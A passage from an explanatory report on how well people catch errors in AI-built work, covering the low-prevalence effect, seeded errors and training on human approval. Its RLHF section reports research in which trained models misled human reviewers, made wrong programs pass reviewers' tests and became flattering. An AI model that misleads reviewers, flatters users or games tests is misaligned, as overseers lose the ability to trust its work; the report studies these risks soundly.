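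People would still have to read the specification. Reading it instead of the work is worthwhile because it is usually much shorter, but the evidence on omissions suggests that they could easily overlook a missing line. Much office work also has no exact specification, so a checker can't prove, for example, that three days is a sensible estimate for building a wall.

How much a reviewer needs a specification depends on the type of error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that in Zietsman's experiments, described earlier, Claude missed some bugs that broke professional rules. But it found five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every attempt without a specification. Programmers generally know the leap-year rule, so a reviewer doesn't need a specification to spot that mistake.

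### When errors are rare

If AI systems make fewer errors, reviewers will see them less often, which may make each one harder to find. Wolfe and colleagues discovered this effect in visual search, where people decide whether each image in a series contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

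When targets are rarer, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. Among 1,000 images, the first group would miss 35 of 500 targets and the second would miss three of ten. Similarly, suppose the error rate in a spreadsheet with 100 formulas falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the detection rate drops from 63% to 40% because errors have become rare. The chance that at least one error survives review still falls from 31% to 6%. But if the spreadsheet also grows to 1,000 formulas, the chance rises to 45%. The drop in detection is therefore most worrying when AI also increases the amount of work to review.

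The effect is well established in visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that no target was present, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. Radiologists and security officers showed the effect, as did novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

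These findings may not carry over to spreadsheets. The studies used medical images and pictures of baggage, objects, shapes and letters, which people usually judge in seconds. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which spreadsheet reviewers rarely do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some of the effect can come from the habit of repeatedly pressing the same key, which people don't do when reading formulas.

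Mind wandering could also easily cause spreadsheet reviewers to miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded that they missed rare targets mainly because their minds had wandered. Someone who has read 400 correct formulas in a row may well stop paying attention. Nearly every spreadsheet in the detection experiments contained errors, often several on one page, so the 60% average detection rate may be too high for people who mostly review correct work.

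Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and showing them the areas they had not yet looked at. Bishop and McDaid's tool, which similarly highlighted unread cells, also made little difference. Having two people search has given mixed results.

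Adding known targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes. When they added extra images containing a T and showed the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary images. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the students improved more on the kind that appeared more often in the extra images.

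An office could try this by seeding errors in some AI-built workbooks before review and revealing them afterwards, which would also measure each reviewer's detection rate. Seeded typing errors probably wouldn't make people better at noticing a missing row, so the office would have to seed omissions and misread instructions too. It would also need to watch for false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that a similar method, which used short bursts of frequent targets, made people report more targets that weren't there.

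Rarity can also affect the AI systems themselves. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that companies pay people to label examples of rare events such as fraud and defects. When the labellers miss some, developers train AI on data with wrong labels.

### Training on human approval

Developers also train AI systems using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model, called the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people can't see an error, they have no reason to mark the answer down for it.

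Training a model to avoid the errors that people catch can make the remaining errors harder to find, even if the model never learns to persuade anyone. Suppose a model makes ten obvious errors, which people catch 90% of the time, and ten hidden ones, which they catch 10% of the time. A reviewer will find half of the 20. If training removes exactly the errors that people catch, one obvious error and nine hidden ones remain, and the next reviewer will find only 18% of them. The model now makes half as many errors, but the number that reviewers miss has fallen only from ten to about eight.

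More worryingly, training may teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more when they were right.

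| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. The researchers had rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests, because people who check programs tend to write only a few simple ones. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

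Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Neither model had the text it needed to identify the right answers, so the training could reward little except a plausible argument.

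The researchers repeated the training for one of the two question-answering setups, this time with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher scores while getting worse at the task. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but the problem also didn't return when they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, so the choice of model or another change must explain part of the difference. They didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems too.

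Wen's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people, and they also come from very old models. The critics still accept that training a model on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future systems.

Later evidence mostly concerns flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and training on those preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which a bias in people's preferences passes into the reward model and then into the trained system's behaviour.

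Agreeing with a user too often is a different fault from building a convincing spreadsheet with a wrong total. Poeltl and colleagues found tidy but wrong workbooks, some with checks that could never fail. Training on approval might produce such workbooks, but they could equally come from imitating professional ones, which also have cover pages and rows of checks. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on reviewers' approval and another on verified answers, then comparing the share of errors that new reviewers find in each copy's workbooks.
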